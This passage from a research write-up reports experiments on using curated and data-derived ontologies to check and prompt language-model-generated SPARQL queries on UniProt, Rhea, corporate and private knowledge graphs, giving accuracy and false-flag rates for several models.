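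The six rules for the WHERE clause are a fairer test. They caught nearly twice as many wrong answers as the researchers' own check with the curated ontology, and their flags were right somewhat more often. But they flagged more than one in five correct answers, possibly because they treat classes under a closed-world assumption. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that OWL doesn't guarantee this reading, but point out that publishers often leave out disjointness axioms that they know to be true.

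The study did not run retries with the Query Check, so it can't show whether the rules would have raised or lowered accuracy on UniProt. It also applied the rules as printed in the 2024 paper, and data.world's product may differ.

SPARQL-LLM's checker did no better than chance, even though it takes its rules from the data. Smeros and colleagues designed it to be fast and left out full reasoning over the ontology. They use it to repair first drafts of queries, but in this test it checked the final answers of agents that had already tested their queries.

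### The same ontologies in the prompt

An ontology can also help before the model answers. With the data-derived ontology in the prompt, the seven models were on average 2.1 points more accurate than with the curated one. Most of this difference comes from the two weakest models, Gemma (8.3 points) and Qwen3-Coder (3.1 points). The other five gained about 0.6 points on average, though Claude Haiku did slightly better with the curated ontology. Haiku was most accurate with neither ontology, at 95.7 percent.

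Using the same ontology in the prompt and in the check seems to weaken the check. The curated ontology's check caught a share of wrong answers 14.3 percentage points lower when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one. A model given the ontology's rules probably breaks them less often, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are ones the check can't detect.

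This suggests putting the data-derived ontology in the prompt and checking against the curated one. With that arrangement, one retry raised average accuracy on UniProt by 1.0 point. On a graph of corporate data, the retry lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy by 3.8 points (1.9 to 5.9). Claude Sonnet's accuracy changed by no more than half a point on any of the four graphs where the researchers tried it.

### Other graphs and human-written questions

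The registered results apply to one graph and seven question templates. The researchers tried to make the harder questions difficult enough that Claude Sonnet would get only 50 to 80 percent of them right without an ontology, but it got more than 95 percent right on the whole test. Memory may be part of the reason, since Sonnet wrote 53.7 percent of the UniProt queries correctly without access to the graph.

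Smaller tests on other graphs suggest that UniProt's curated ontology is better than most as a check. The curated check flagged 15.1 to 19.2 percent of each model's correct answers on UniProt, 20.5 to 25.9 percent on the corporate graph, and 23.2 to 63.0 percent on Rhea, with its four undeclared properties. These ranges leave out Qwen3-Coder, which gave too few correct answers to measure. The data-derived ontology flagged few correct answers on all three graphs, but it also caught few wrong ones. Its advantage when included in the prompt did not extend to Rhea, where it clearly helped only the two weakest models.

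The worst results came from a private graph of nearly a billion triples, where the curated check flagged 56.3 to 72.8 percent of the correct answers. Most of the data used different identifiers from the ontology, often for the same things. An expert spent three hours matching 115 of the ontology's terms to the data's identifiers, which should have reduced the false alarms, but the check then flagged 69.7 to 85.1 percent. Other researchers can't examine this graph to find out why.

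Results differed for questions written by people. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet and Qwen3.8 on 170 UniProt questions from the collection by Bolleman and colleagues. Sonnet answered only 11.8 percent correctly and Qwen3.8 only 9.0 percent. Some failures may be due to the questions, which often don't specify what the answer should contain.

On Sonnet's answers to these questions, the curated check caught 34.3 percent of the wrong answers and flagged 11.7 percent of the correct ones. Nearly all its flags were right, but nearly nine in ten random flags would have been right because most answers were wrong. The check beat random flags by 8.7 points (1.9 to 15.5), a clearer advantage than on the generated questions. It had no advantage on 101 human-written questions about Rhea.
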